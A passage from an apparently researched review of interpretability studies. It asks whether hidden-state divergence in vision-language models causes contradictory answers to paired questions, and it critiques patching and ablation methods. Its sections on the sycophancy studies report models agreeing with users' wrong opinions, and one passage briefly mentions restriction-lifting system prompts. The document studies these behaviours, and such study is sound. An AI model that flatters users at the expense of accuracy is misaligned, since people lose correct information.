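In other cases, centring makes little difference. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared hidden-state similarities with patterns in the models' word associations, and the best fit explained 69% of the variation with centring and 67% without. Raw similarities can also be informative when their average is very high. Wagh and Singh found an average similarity of 0.984 over 1,500 pairs of sentences in RoBERTa, yet the ranking of the pairs had a correlation of 0.65 with human ratings of similarity in meaning. The gap that Lv and colleagues found might therefore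 remain after centring.

### Which token, and after which words?

Lv and colleagues say they compare "paired responses" but do not specify a token position. They also analysed individual neurons, and that analysis covers the generated tokens, so the hidden states they compare may also come from text the model wrote.

In that case, the contradiction could have caused the divergence. Every state after the first word of a reply depends on the words already written. A consistent model might reply "No, the bus is red in one and green in the other" to the first question and "Yes, the bus is red in one and green in the other" to its opposite. After the first word, the two texts are identical, so the states should be very similar. A model that contradicts itself might reply "Yes, both show a bus on a city street" and "Yes, the bus has changed colour". Any model would form different states when processing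 these texts, because they are about different things. The states in the two runs might have been almost identical until the first few words of the replies.

Replies of different lengths are also hard to compare because their tokens don't line up. A researcher has to average over each reply or pick one position, such as the last. The last token is often a full stop, and the dominant dimensions in the models Timkey and van Schijndel studied were especially sensitive to full stops.

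Contradictory pairs contain the same answer word twice, so the simplest prediction at that word is still the reverse of what Lv and colleagues found. The prediction isn't strong, because the difference between yes and no may be a small part of the state, and other differences between the runs could outweigh it. But the reported result still needs an explanation beyond the answer words, such as different text later in the replies.

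The left end of each similarity curve could help to show which tokens the researchers compared. If they compared the last token of the prompt, all the curves start at 1, because that token is the same in both runs. If they compared the answer word, contradictory pairs start at 1, because the word is the same in both runs, and consistent pairs start below 1, because the words differ. If they averaged over whole replies, the starting value depends on how many words the replies have in common, and a gap between the two groups there would mean that replies in one group shared more words than replies in the other.

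### Causes that could raise both

Even if the divergence comes before the answer, something else could cause both the divergence and the contradiction, most obviously an alteration that is hard to see. When the photographs contain little visible evidence of the alteration, the wording of the question may have more influence on the model's internal states and on its answers, making the states less similar and a contradiction more likely.

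As the contradiction rates showed, though, difficulty doesn't have the same direction of effect in every model. If contradictions are most common for alterations that a model detects about half the time, comparing contradictory and consistent pairs may amount to comparing photographs with borderline alterations to photographs with alterations that the model always or never detects.

Uncertainty could have a similar effect. If a model's scores for yes and no are nearly equal, a small shift in them caused by wording is enough to change the answer, while a confident model can give the same answer despite the same shift. An uncertain model may also write more varied replies, which would lower the similarity of states taken from the generated text.

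Reply length could also explain the fall in cosine similarity, if the contradictory pairs happened to have longer replies. Longer replies leave more room for the two texts to differ, and they contain more claims that might conflict.

### Controls that would help

The following controls would narrow down the explanations and show whether there is still an association to explain. They wouldn't establish a cause, which takes an intervention such as activation patching.

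- Compare the states at the last token of the prompt. The model hasn't written anything at that point, so a difference in the replies can't have caused the divergence. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, used this position in Google's Gemma 3 4B to study how the model represents contradictory and paradoxical statements.

- Subtract the mean, and preferably standardise each dimension too. This removes the direction that all inputs share and stops a few dimensions from deciding the result. It would also help to report the size of the shared component for each group. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) divides the length of the average state by the average length of the states. In the worked example above, this ratio is about 0.995 for c = 10 and 0.91 for c = 2.2, so it would reveal a shared component that is smaller for contradictory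 pairs.

- Add reference pairs. "Are the two pictures the same?" and "Are the two photos the same?" have the same correct answer, so their similarity shows how much a change of wording matters by itself. If it is also low for the photographs on which the model contradicts itself, the divergence has more to do with those photographs than with the opposition between the questions. Asking one question about unrelated photographs gives the other end of the scale, the similarity of states that have no picture in common.

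- Match the contradictory and consistent pairs on difficulty and length. The best measure of difficulty would be how often the model itself notices the alteration over repeated runs, because the number of objects in the scene is only a rough guide. Park and colleagues show how much matching can matter. They found that questions mixing English with another language lie closer to the English version when they use English grammar. Those questions also contain more English words. When the researchers restricted the comparison to questions with nearly equal shares of both languages, the effect shrank by about 70% in the two models they checked, but it remained statistically significant.

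- Use the divergence to predict contradictions on photographs that played no part in the analysis. A gap between a few chosen examples may not hold for new ones, and a prediction can compete directly with simpler ones based on difficulty, reply length or the gap between the yes and no scores. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. Qwen2.5-VL-7B contradicts itself on 12.2% of hard pairs, so a rule that never predicts a contradiction is right 87.8% of the time. Lee used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class and gives such a rule 50%. He kept all versions of a statement together, so that his probe never trained on one wording and faced another in the test. The probe separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 79%, against 54% for a classifier that knew only the number of tokens and at most 52% for classifiers based on the words or characters.

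## Do other studies find that internal divergence and inconsistent answers go together?

In the studies that measured both, internal divergence and inconsistent answers are weakly linked. Inputs with less similar hidden states tend to get conflicting answers more often, but most answers stay the same even after a large change in the hidden states, and some change after a very small one.

Three studies supply most of the evidence. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave vision-language models the same questions as text and as pictures of text. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, altered pictures and repeated the question. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, reworded text-only questions. Together with the result of Lv and colleagues, their findings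 fill all four cells of a two-by-two table:

| | Answers agree | Answers conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states similar | Wani and colleagues: 94% of answers after a small shift of the picture. Shi and colleagues: 84% of answers on stable items. Van Sprang and colleagues: the more consistent models. Lv and colleagues: consistent pairs. | Wani and colleagues: the other 6%. Shi and colleagues: the other 16%. |
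| Hidden states divergent | Wani and colleagues: 81% of answers after someone adds misleading text to the picture. Shi and colleagues: 66% of answers on unstable items. | Wani and colleagues: the other 19%. Shi and colleagues: the other 34%. Van Sprang and colleagues: the less consistent models. Lv and colleagues: contradictory pairs. |

Each study uses its own cutoff between similar and divergent representations, so the rows don't correspond to a fixed cosine similarity. Only Lv and colleagues asked opposite questions. In the other three studies, the right answer stays the same, so any change of answer is an inconsistency.

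### The same content as text and as a picture

Van Sprang and colleagues took questions from three existing benchmarks (general knowledge, school science and maths word problems) and added newly generated systems of equations. They put each question to 15 models as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. To rule out reading errors, they scored each model on questions whose text it had transcribed perfectly. The share of questions that a model answered the same way in all three formats ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini.

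The analysis of hidden states covers only the 11 of 15 models with downloadable weights, and it uses different material. For each of 1,000 items from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the researchers compared the photograph, the object's name as text, and a picture of the written name. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each version and computed cosine similarities. They counted how often a picture's most similar text was its own name, and used the result from each model's best layer.

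A direction that all the states share affects this count less than it affects raw cosine similarity, because it raises all 1,000 similarities together and so has little effect on which is highest. Models that matched pictures to names more often were also more consistent on the benchmark, and the same held for pictures of written names.

But this is a correlation across at most 11 models. It doesn't show that, within one model, the questions with divergent states are the ones that get conflicting answers. General ability could also explain the correlation, because accurate models can't be very inconsistent. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got 92.9% of the science questions right in each of the three formats. Even if it never missed the same question in two formats, its errors would affect only 21.3% of the questions, so it must have answered at least 78.7% consistently. Its actual consistency was also 92.9%.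 Van Sprang and colleagues also found that consistency tends to rise with a model's score on MMMU, a general benchmark of questions about pictures.

The researchers also ran a test closer to paired binary questions, asking yes/no questions about chess positions shown as a photograph of the board, a diagram and a text description. The answers again varied with the format, but the researchers do not report hidden-state similarities for these positions. They leave open whether the link between internal divergence and inconsistent answers is causal.

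### Small changes to a picture

Wani and colleagues measured hidden states and answers on the same benchmark questions. Their main experiments used Qwen3-VL-2B and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from SEED-Bench, a test of picture understanding. They shifted each picture by up to 16 pixels, padded or cropped it, shrank it to 90%, or rotated it by 30 degrees. They also printed a sentence such as "Answer is B" on the picture, always naming an option the model had not chosen. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

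The table compares Qwen3-VL-2B with Gemma-3-12B, another of the eight models they tested. The similarities are for the last token before the answer, at the final layer, with the answer options in the prompt.

| Change to the picture | Qwen3-VL-2B: cosine similarity | Answers changed | Gemma-3-12B: cosine similarity | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.995 | 6.2% | 0.994 | 14.5% |
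| Pad or crop | 0.995 | 6.5% | 0.992 | 15.4% |
| Shrink | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0.995 | 11.3% |
| Shrink and pad | 0.992 | 8.0% | 0.990 | 17.8% |
| Rotate | 0.976 | 12.2% | 0.974 | 25.9% |
| Misleading text | 0.918 | 19.2% | 0.937 | 31.6% |

In both models, the kinds of change that move the hidden states further also change more answers. For Gemma-3-12B, ranking them by either measure gives the same order, even when the two controls that Wani and colleagues ran, random letters and an empty box, are included. These results are good evidence for a link, although the paper's title emphasizes that answers can stay the same while representations differ.

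However, the similarity value is a poor guide to how often a model changes its answer. Rotation gives nearly the same similarity in the two models, but Gemma-3-12B changes its answer twice as often. The misleading text also shows how a third factor can produce both internal divergence and inconsistent answers. A model that reads the added sentence should form a different hidden state because the picture has changed, and the sentence also suggests a different answer.

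Wani and colleagues don't separately report how far the hidden states move when the answer stays the same, but their averages set a minimum. In one comparison, they averaged the hidden states over an answer that Qwen3-VL-2B wrote in its own words. Measured by one minus the cosine similarity, misleading text moved the states by an average of 77.7% of the typical distance between unrelated pictures (standard deviation 88.6), compared with 4.1% for a shift.

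Let D be the gap in average distance between the 19.2% of cases where the answer changed and the 80.8% where it didn't. That gap alone produces a standard deviation of

D × √(0.192 × 0.808) = 0.394 D

This can't exceed the total of 88.6, so D is at most 225. The average for unchanged answers, 77.7 − 0.192 D, is therefore at least 34.5%. Even when the model kept its answer, its states moved on average at least a third of the way to those of an unrelated picture.

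New wording could account for part of the distance, even where the preferred option stayed the same, because the states come from text that the model wrote. The effect is much smaller in Gemma-3. By the same measure, misleading text moved the states by 18% of the distance between unrelated pictures in the 4B model and by 21% in the 12B model.

A similar calculation applies to the opposite case, where the states barely move but the answer changes. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the average similarity at the last token before the answer was 0.995 after a shift, and 6.2% of answers changed. If the cases with changed answers accounted for all of the 0.005 shortfall from 1, their average similarity would be about 0.92, the same as the average after misleading text, which left four-fifths of the answers unchanged. Cases with unchanged answers surely account for some of the movement, so the similarity for the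 changed ones was higher than that.

### Reworded questions

Shi and colleagues tested 16 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Gemma-3 and Llama 3 families. Their benchmark has 4,411 facts and maths problems, and 76,766 variants that paraphrase the question, change its format, add context or translate it. They took the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, from the last quarter of the layers, so the reply can't have affected them.

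They then removed the movement that all items share. For each kind of rewording, they used items other than the one they were measuring to fit a rotation, a scaling and a shift that together bring the reworded states as close as possible to the original ones. This removed 93% to 96% of the squared distance, so most of the change in a hidden state after a rewording does not depend on the particular question.

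They divided the remaining distance by the typical distance between two items of the same type, such as two facts about the same relation. If d is the result, their stability score is

stability = 1 / (1 + d)

A score of 0.5 means that rewording a question moves the model's hidden state as far as switching to a different item would. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.407 on factual questions, which corresponds to a d of 1.46, but it still answered 81.4% of them correctly. A hidden state can therefore move a long way by this measure while the model still gets the answer right.

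However, stability is correlated with consistency. The researchers selected items that a model answered correctly in the original wording, computed stability from some kinds of rewording, and measured accuracy on a different kind. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 83.8% for the more stable items and 66.3% for the less stable ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.20 if the two groups are equal in size.

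Even this may overstate what the movement of an individual state contributes, because some kinds of fact are harder than others and some rewordings are more disruptive. To check, Shi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which answers would change, when it was already given the model, the type of fact and the kind of rewording. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen changed answer above a randomly chosen unchanged one (50% is chance). Adding the item's own movement raised AUROC by 1.2 percentage points, a small but real contribution. When they corrected for the wrong kind of rewording, the gain was only 0.11 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

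Their results also show why comparing models can't replace comparing questions. Within a model, accuracy is generally higher on more stable items. But across the 16 models, the correlation between average stability and average accuracy, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.05. From Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1% while stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

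Shi and colleagues used activation patching to go beyond correlation. They replaced the state at the last token of a reworded question with the state from the original wording. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer in 87% of cases, against 7% when the new state came from a different item with the same relation. Between 40% and 50% of the way through the network, the two rates were almost equal (38% and 36%). The late states evidently carry the answer to the specific question, as one would expect, since the model computes the first word of its answer from the last of these states. The experiment doesn't show what made the reworded question's state go wrong.

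### Why opposite questions reverse the expectation

All four cells of the table fit a simple account in which the choice between yes and no depends on a single direction in the final hidden state. Let g be the score of "yes" minus the score of "no" in the first run, and let c be the change in that difference from the first run to the second. The answer changes only if c has the opposite sign to g and is larger in size.

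If g is 0.1, a c of −0.2 is enough to turn a yes into a no, even though the state has hardly moved. If g is 5, the answer is still yes after a much larger movement with a c of −2. Cosine similarity also depends on thousands of other directions, so it is only a rough guide to c, and it contains no information about g. Larger movements will often come with a larger c, which would explain why internal divergence and inconsistent answers are linked, but only loosely.

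On this account, more movement should mean more inconsistency for paraphrases and altered pictures, but less for opposite questions, because a model contradicts itself when c is too small to switch its answer. Based on the other studies, we would therefore expect more divergence in consistent pairs, but Lv and colleagues found more in contradictory ones.

The finding may still be right, since other differences between the two runs could outweigh the difference between yes and no. But the other studies don't replicate it, because they show that hidden states and answers tend to change together, and in a contradictory pair the model gives the same one-word answer both times.

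### What does prediction add?

Lv and colleagues compared two groups, and a difference between group averages may be little help in judging individual cases. Suppose the similarities of 1,000 contradictory and 1,000 consistent pairs follow two bell curves of the same width, with centres 0.2 standard deviations apart. The gap would be 4.5 times its standard error, so it would almost certainly be real. But the AUROC would be only 56%, meaning that someone shown one similarity from each group would correctly pick the contradictory pair just 56% of the time. Predicting inconsistency in new examples is therefore a harder test than finding a gap between groups.

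*Understanding Consistency Through Internal Representations in Large Vision-Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, estimates from a single run whether a model's answers will stay the same when someone paraphrases or restyles the input. Both the model's hidden states and its output scores carried information about this. The paper's explanation is that inputs with consistent answers lie in familiar regions of the model's representation space, while inputs with unstable answers deviate from those regions in ways that can be detected before any inconsistency appears in the text.

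That is evidence that inconsistency has internal precursors, but not that it comes from divergence between two runs, since the method uses only one. The classifier could instead be detecting the model's uncertainty, such as a near-tie between "yes" and "no", which requires no information about how the states would move. This is a serious possibility because the output scores predict inconsistency too. To test it, researchers could give the classifier the gap between the scores and measure how much adding the hidden states improves its predictions.

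Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, compared several signals of this kind in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They predicted whether an answer was correct, which isn't the same as whether it was consistent. On 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture, their AUROC scores, in percent, were:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
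|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Probability of the chosen answer | 54 | 55 | 53 |
| Agreement across ten sampled answers | 78 | 81 | 79 |
| Probe on hidden states, best layer | 95.6 | 73.8 | 97.1 |

An attention map shows how much weight the model gives to each part of the picture. How concentrated that weight was had essentially no relation to whether the answer was correct, with correlations of 0.001 and −0.012 over 3,090 questions. Agreement across ten sampled answers had a correlation of 0.429 with correctness, and when all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time.

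The probe scores are less reliable than they look. Mann and colleagues report the same three scores, to the last decimal, for a second benchmark of 90 open-ended questions, so the two sets probably aren't separate measurements. A simpler linear probe on the last hidden state reached only 62%. On two further benchmarks, the probe did better than the answer's probability in three of six comparisons and worse in the other three. For PaliGemma on general questions about pictures, the probe scored 79.5%, compared with 89.2% for the answer's probability. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, a conference version of the work, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues repeat that probes scored above 95% in the strongest settings. But they mainly conclude that hidden states and other internal measures are a better guide to reliability than the sharpness of attention maps alone, a narrower claim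 that the evidence supports more clearly.

When the researchers ablated, or switched off, parts of the network, they found that a good predictor of correctness need not be a cause of it. In LLaVA-1.5, switching off the five neurons most informative about correctness lowered accuracy on 200 questions from 54.5% to 52.5%, a net loss of four correct answers, while switching off five random neurons had no effect. In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, switching off the ten most predictive neurons changed accuracy by less than a point. The shape of the attention did not predict correctness, but hiding the 30% of the picture that received the most attention cut accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma.

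### Is divergence enough to produce a contradiction?

Mann and colleagues also tried much larger ablations, which in effect force the hidden states to diverge. Switching off 1,000 of the 2,048 dimensions in one of PaliGemma's most predictive layers reduced accuracy from 97% to 96%. In Qwen2-VL, switching off 2,000 of 3,584 raised it from 55% to 57%. The Qwen2-VL result is weaker evidence, because accuracy can stay about the same while answers change in both directions, and 55% is already close to chance if the questions are yes/no. PaliGemma answered 97 of 100 questions correctly before the ablation and 96 after, so at most seven answers can have changed from right to wrong or back.

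Divergence does not seem to be sufficient for a contradiction. Misleading text moved Qwen3-VL-2B's states substantially even where the answer stayed the same, and Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer for about two-thirds of its least stable items (lower left of the two-by-two table). A large divergence does not seem to be necessary either, since some answers changed when the states had barely moved (upper right).

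All the evidence fits a weaker claim, that divergence makes a change of answer more likely, especially when the model was close to undecided. Someone could still defend the stronger claim by arguing that none of these cases involves opposite questions, or that only a particular kind of divergence matters. The second argument may well be right, but if it is, a fall in cosine similarity isn't enough, because cosine similarity doesn't distinguish between kinds of divergence.

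The most direct counterexamples would be pairs from the photographs themselves whose hidden states diverge as much as in a typical contradiction, even though the two answers are consistent. Finding them requires the similarity for each pair, because group averages don't show how many such pairs there are.

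## Does the divergence cause the contradiction?

Whether the divergence causes the contradictions is still an open question, because none of the studies in this section patches hidden states for the photograph pairs on which Lv and colleagues base their claim. Their intervention changes something else, and the other studies are about related failures, such as agreeing with a user's mistake or calling a blue banana yellow.

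Consistent answers also require some divergence, along the direction that separates yes from no, so divergence alone can't fully explain contradictions. The claim can only be that contradictions come from the wrong kind of divergence, or from too much divergence in other directions.

### How to patch a pair of questions

The photographs always differ, so in a yes/yes pair the wrong answer is the one to "same?". That run is the recipient, which the researchers try to repair. The donor is a run that supplies the replacement state. The experiment would go like this:

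1. Run both questions and store the hidden states at every layer and position, along with the score of "yes" minus the score of "no". Put the pictures first, so that the image tokens have identical states in both runs. "The same" is one word longer than "different", so use "identical" instead to keep the later tokens aligned.
2. Choose a donor: a run of the same question on photographs for which the model answers both questions correctly.
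3. In the recipient, replace the state of one token after one layer with the donor's state, and let the remaining layers run normally.
4. Record the new yes-minus-no score.
5. Repeat for every layer, and for each token from the first differing word onwards.
6. Repeat all of this with other donors. The recipient's own state should change nothing. States from random pairs show how much any foreign state disturbs the model. Patches from one consistent pair into another show what a transplant does when there is no contradiction to repair.

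A convenient measure is the share of the gap between recipient and donor that the patch closes:

recovery = (patched score − original score) / (donor score − original score)

For example, suppose the yes-minus-no score is 2 in the recipient and −3 in the donor. If patching layer 20 lowers the recipient's score to −1, its answer changes from yes to no, and the recovery is (−1 − 2)/(−3 − 2) = 0.6.

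A donor run on different photographs also carries over information about those photographs. A better donor would use the same photographs with a more obvious alteration, such as a red bus changed to bright green instead of a slightly different red.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the patch removed the contradiction. A patch that pushes the model towards "no" in general would turn yes/yes into no/no, which is still a contradiction. So the researchers also have to patch the "different?" run, with its own donor, and report the contradiction rate as well as the number of changed answers.

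### Which results would support a deep-layer cause?

Recovery at the last token will probably rise with depth whatever caused the contradiction, because the late states already contain the answer. It rose with depth when Shi and colleagues patched reworded questions. High recovery in the deep layers is therefore weak evidence on its own that the divergence causes the contradiction. The evidence would be stronger if recovery rose differently in contradictory pairs than in consistent ones.

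Lv and colleagues suspect the feed-forward parts in particular. In their measurements, attention changed the hidden state by about the same amount whether or not the model contradicted itself, while the feed-forward parts changed it much more when it did. This suggests a sharper test, in which researchers replace only the feed-forward updates in the layers where similarity falls. Three results together would support a deep-layer cause:

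- Feed-forward updates from consistent pairs repair contradictions more often than attention updates from the same layers, or feed-forward updates from earlier layers.
- The reverse patch makes consistent pairs contradictory.
- Updates of the same size from random pairs do neither.

Other results would count against divergence as the cause. For example, replacing the image tokens' states in an early layer with those from a donor whose alteration is more obvious might repair most pairs. When the pictures come before the question, the original image states are the same for both questions, so such a repair would mean that the contradiction begins before any divergence, though the deep layers might pass it on.

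Researchers could also test the divergence by moving the two runs' states closer together at a given layer, for example by replacing each with a weighted average of the two. If contradictions remained as common, the distance between the states wouldn't be causing them. This test has to avoid the last layer, because averaging two states that favour "yes" there gives another state that favours "yes".

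### Why patching the last layer proves little

Only normalisation and scoring remain after the last layer, so replacing the last token's state at that point gives exactly the donor's scores, and the recovery is always 1. A donor that answers "no" will make any recipient answer "no", whatever made their answers differ. In a contradictory pair, the two runs already give the same answer, so swapping their final states changes neither answer.

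An experiment on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, has this problem. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models multiple-choice exam questions, with or without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The stated opinion was always wrong, and the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

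To find where this happens, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final scoring step to a state from an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preference between the right answer and the user's answer shifted around layer 19. They then measured how much the user's opinion changed the logit-lens probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and report that this divergence peaked around layer 23. They describe a two-step process in which the preference shifts first, followed by a deeper change in the representation.

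If that order is right, the divergence comes too late to have started the shift. But the delay of four layers could come entirely from a difference in sensitivity between the two measures. The preference measure rescales the scores of the four options so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which makes even a tiny change in their order visible. If the four letters have little probability in the middle layers, the same change barely affects the divergence, which is measured over the whole vocabulary. Neither measure is the distance between hidden states that Lv and colleagues used.

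Wang and colleagues patched the layer with the greatest divergence, which they now give as layer 32, not 23. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so this is the last one. In Qwen2.5-7B they patched layer 27 of 28, which is also the last if the count starts at zero. In Llama, patching in states from runs without the opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse patch raised it to 47%. They conclude that late-layer representations cause sycophancy. This is true in that the final state determines the next word, but patching the last layer would have a similar effect with any two prompts that have different answers. Patching a range of layers, including 16 to 23, would have been more informative.

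### What SAGE changes

Lv and colleagues did intervene on their own photograph pairs, with a method called SAGE, which needs no further training. It has three stages:

- It strengthens attention to the image tokens.
- In each layer, it compares the attention update with the feed-forward update. If they differ by more than a threshold, it multiplies the feed-forward update by 0.9 before adding it to the residual stream.
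- It runs the model a second time with the most relevant parts of the picture masked, then raises the scores of words that depend on those parts.

They tested SAGE on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding one stage at a time. They measured the *consistency ratio*, which compares the differences the model describes when asked "same?" with those it describes when asked "different?". GPT-4o labels each pair of descriptions as consistent (+1), contradictory (−1) or ambiguous (+0.5). The ratio is the sum of these values divided by the total number of descriptions, so a higher ratio is better. The table also gives a score for naming the right kind of object.

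| Method | Consistency ratio (%) | Right kind of object (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| With stronger attention to the pictures | 39.1 | 37.2 |
| With feed-forward scaling as well | 40.3 | 41.4 |
| With the masked picture as well (full SAGE) | 43.8 | 42.1 |

Feed-forward scaling, the stage that bears on the claim, raised the score by 1.2 points, from 39.1 to 40.3. Another experiment suggests that this gain is uncertain. They varied the strength of the last stage, and setting it to zero should give the same 40.3 as leaving that stage out. They report 39.5, only 0.4 points above the score without feed-forward scaling. They also never tested the scaling without the first stage. Zoom-Refine, a method that has the model look again at part of the picture, reached 39.7.

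The masked-picture stage accounts for 3.5 points of the 5.6-point gain. It adjusts word scores after the model has computed its hidden states, so the experiment suggests, if anything, that changing the read-out helps more than changing the deep representations.

The consistency ratio also excludes the yes/no answers, so it doesn't show whether contradictory pairs became rarer. Lv and colleagues say in the appendix that SAGE reduces the contradiction rate, but the figures they cite are for the consistency ratio, which has the same abbreviation and went up. They report neither the yes/no contradiction rate nor the similarity of hidden states after applying SAGE.

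The ratio can even rise without better agreement. By the published formula, a model that describes the same single difference under both questions scores 1/2, or 50%. A model that describes the same three differences both times has three matching combinations and six others. If GPT-4o labels those six as ambiguous, the score is (3 + 3)/6, or 100%. Describing more differences can therefore raise the ratio. Vaguer descriptions can too, because an ambiguous combination adds half a point, while a contradictory one subtracts a whole point.

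It's also unclear that the scaling would reduce the divergence. The trigger for scaling compares two updates within a single run, not the states of the two runs. In the imaginary two-layer model from the start of this report, multiplying the second layer's updates by 0.9 would raise the final similarity only from 0.71 to 0.72. The effect could be larger over many layers, but Lv and colleagues would have to measure it. They chose the factor of 0.9 using MME, a general benchmark, on which LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 1,452 without scaling, 1,521 with a factor of 0.9 and 1,351 with a factor of 0.6. Mild scaling can therefore improve a model's general performance, which might also explain the small gain on the photographs.

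### Do the layers that change most matter most?

Inferring a cause from a fall in similarity assumes that the outcome is decided where the states differ most. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found otherwise for sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer language model. They wrote 948 situations with social pressure to agree and had the model respond with different personas: one that agrees out of warmth, one that seeks approval, one that avoids conflict, and a neutral one.

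Layer 18 separated the three kinds of sycophancy best of the six layers examined, but removing the directions that distinguished them at that layer had little effect on the output. The same removal had about 80 times more effect at layer 22 for the warm persona and at layer 26 for the conflict-avoiding one. Under the logit lens, the predicted words for the three kinds were nearly identical until about layer 23. A difference can therefore be clear in the hidden states several layers before it affects what the model writes.

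Even the later effects were small. Jain and colleagues measured how necessary a set of directions is with

necessity = (effect of removing them − effect of removing random directions) / (effect of erasing the whole layer − effect of removing random directions)

A value of 0 means that the directions matter no more than random ones, and 1 means that they account for the layer's whole effect. The highest value was 0.063. Adding the directions to a neutral run produced 98% of the behavioural shift for the approval-seeking persona and 86% for the warm one, but only 40% for the conflict-avoiding one. So a difference can be enough to produce a behaviour even if removing it has little effect, because the model has other ways to produce the same behaviour. If contradictory answers worked this way, adding the divergence to a consistent pair would make it contradictory, but removing it from a contradictory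 pair wouldn't make it consistent.

Their raw cosine similarities also give reason for caution about the 0.99 that Lv and colleagues take as a sign of a single stable view. Two different personas in the same situation also had a similarity of about 0.99, yet a linear probe distinguished the kinds of sycophancy perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

Usama and Chang (*The System Prompt Illusion*, 2026) reach the opposite conclusion about the layers that change most. They gave 17 language models various system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message) and measured how much each layer's representations changed. In each model, they then replaced the states in the five most-changed layers with states from a run without the system prompt, and did the same for the five least-changed layers. Replacing the states in the most-changed layers had the larger effect in 16 of the 17 models.

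The test was easy to pass. It used ten coding questions per model and measured the share of output lines that looked like code. A model passed if the two effects differed by more than 0.01, and the effect could go in either direction. The two sets of patches also changed the states by different amounts. If a layer's states are nearly the same with and without the system prompt, replacing one with the other has little effect, whatever that layer's role. To show that the most-changed layers matter more, Usama and Chang would have to compare changes of equal size. Jain and colleagues come closer, because they subtract the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

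Usama and Chang also found that the amount of change indicates little about its content. Safety instructions and instructions that lift all restrictions have opposite meanings, but they changed the same layers by similar amounts, with a correlation of 0.997 between the two profiles.

### Encoding failure or read-out failure?

A wrong answer about the photographs can be an *encoding failure*, in which the hidden states lack the necessary information, or a *read-out failure*, in which the hidden states contain the information but it doesn't determine the answer. A divergence in the deep layers could accompany either failure.

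Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested this by asking ten vision-language models of up to 72 billion parameters about 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The models sometimes answered "yellow", the usual colour, but a probe could still read the blue from hidden states a tenth of the way through the network, with almost the same confidence as when the models answered "blue". The strength of the encoding, measured by how far the hidden states differ from those for an ordinary yellow banana, predicted which answer a model gave hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.528).

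The gap between the two colours' scores at the last layer did predict success, with a correlation of 0.847. This correlation is across seven models, not individual answers, and part of it holds by definition. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues count an answer as right if "blue" has the higher score at the last layer, so models with a larger average gap in favour of "blue" tend to have more right answers. We can't tell from the correlation what creates the gap.

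Their patching experiment is more informative. They ran each model on the blue banana and inserted states from a run on the ordinary yellow one, at a layer chosen from their analysis of where "blue" overtakes "yellow". Replacing only the last token's state changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in at most 1% of cases, while replacing the states of all tokens did so in 60% to 84%. In most models, replacing only the image tokens' states had nearly the same effect as replacing them all, and replacing only the text tokens' states had almost none.

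These patches turn right answers into wrong ones, so they show where the information about the picture is, not how to repair a failure. The paper treats the lack of changes from "yellow" to "blue" as further evidence, but the donor run contained no blue banana, so it couldn't have supplied that answer. The failure of last-token patching also depends on the layer, since patching at the last layer would have reproduced the donor's answer every time.

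Paired questions would need a patch at a different position. The banana runs ask the same question about different pictures, whereas "same?" and "different?" are asked about the same pictures. If the pictures come before the question, the image tokens have identical activations in both runs, so swapping them does nothing. The patch has to cover the question's tokens or use a donor run with other pictures.

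Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to repair the failures by adding the average difference between unusual and ordinary pictures to the hidden states. In InternVL2-8B, this raised accuracy from 83.6% to 87.0% at layer 3, but by only 0.3 points at layer 26 of 32. The gain at layer 3 is probably somewhat inflated, because it amounts to a net ten answers out of 293 and is the best result from five layers. Still, if the failures could be fixed only in the deep layers, one would expect a larger gain at layer 26 than at layer 3.

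*Ask Twice, Look Twice* also attributes failures to the read-out. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that put the question before the picture with prompts that put it after. On NaturalBench, Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question in a group correctly for 27.0% of groups with the question first and 35.1% with the question last. Putting the question first changed the hidden states of the image tokens more. Their average cosine similarity to the states for the picture alone was 0.86, compared with 0.91. Abhinandan and colleagues consider this change harmless because the states moved towards concepts in the question, and repeating the question after the picture recovered most of the lost accuracy without undoing the change.

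An experiment with 250 yes/no questions tested for a cause by blocking the answer position from attending directly to selected tokens. When the question came last, blocking it lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and blocking the picture had no effect. When the question came first, blocking it had no effect, and blocking the picture lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Blocking random text of the same length had almost no effect. The position of the question therefore changes which tokens the answer depends on.

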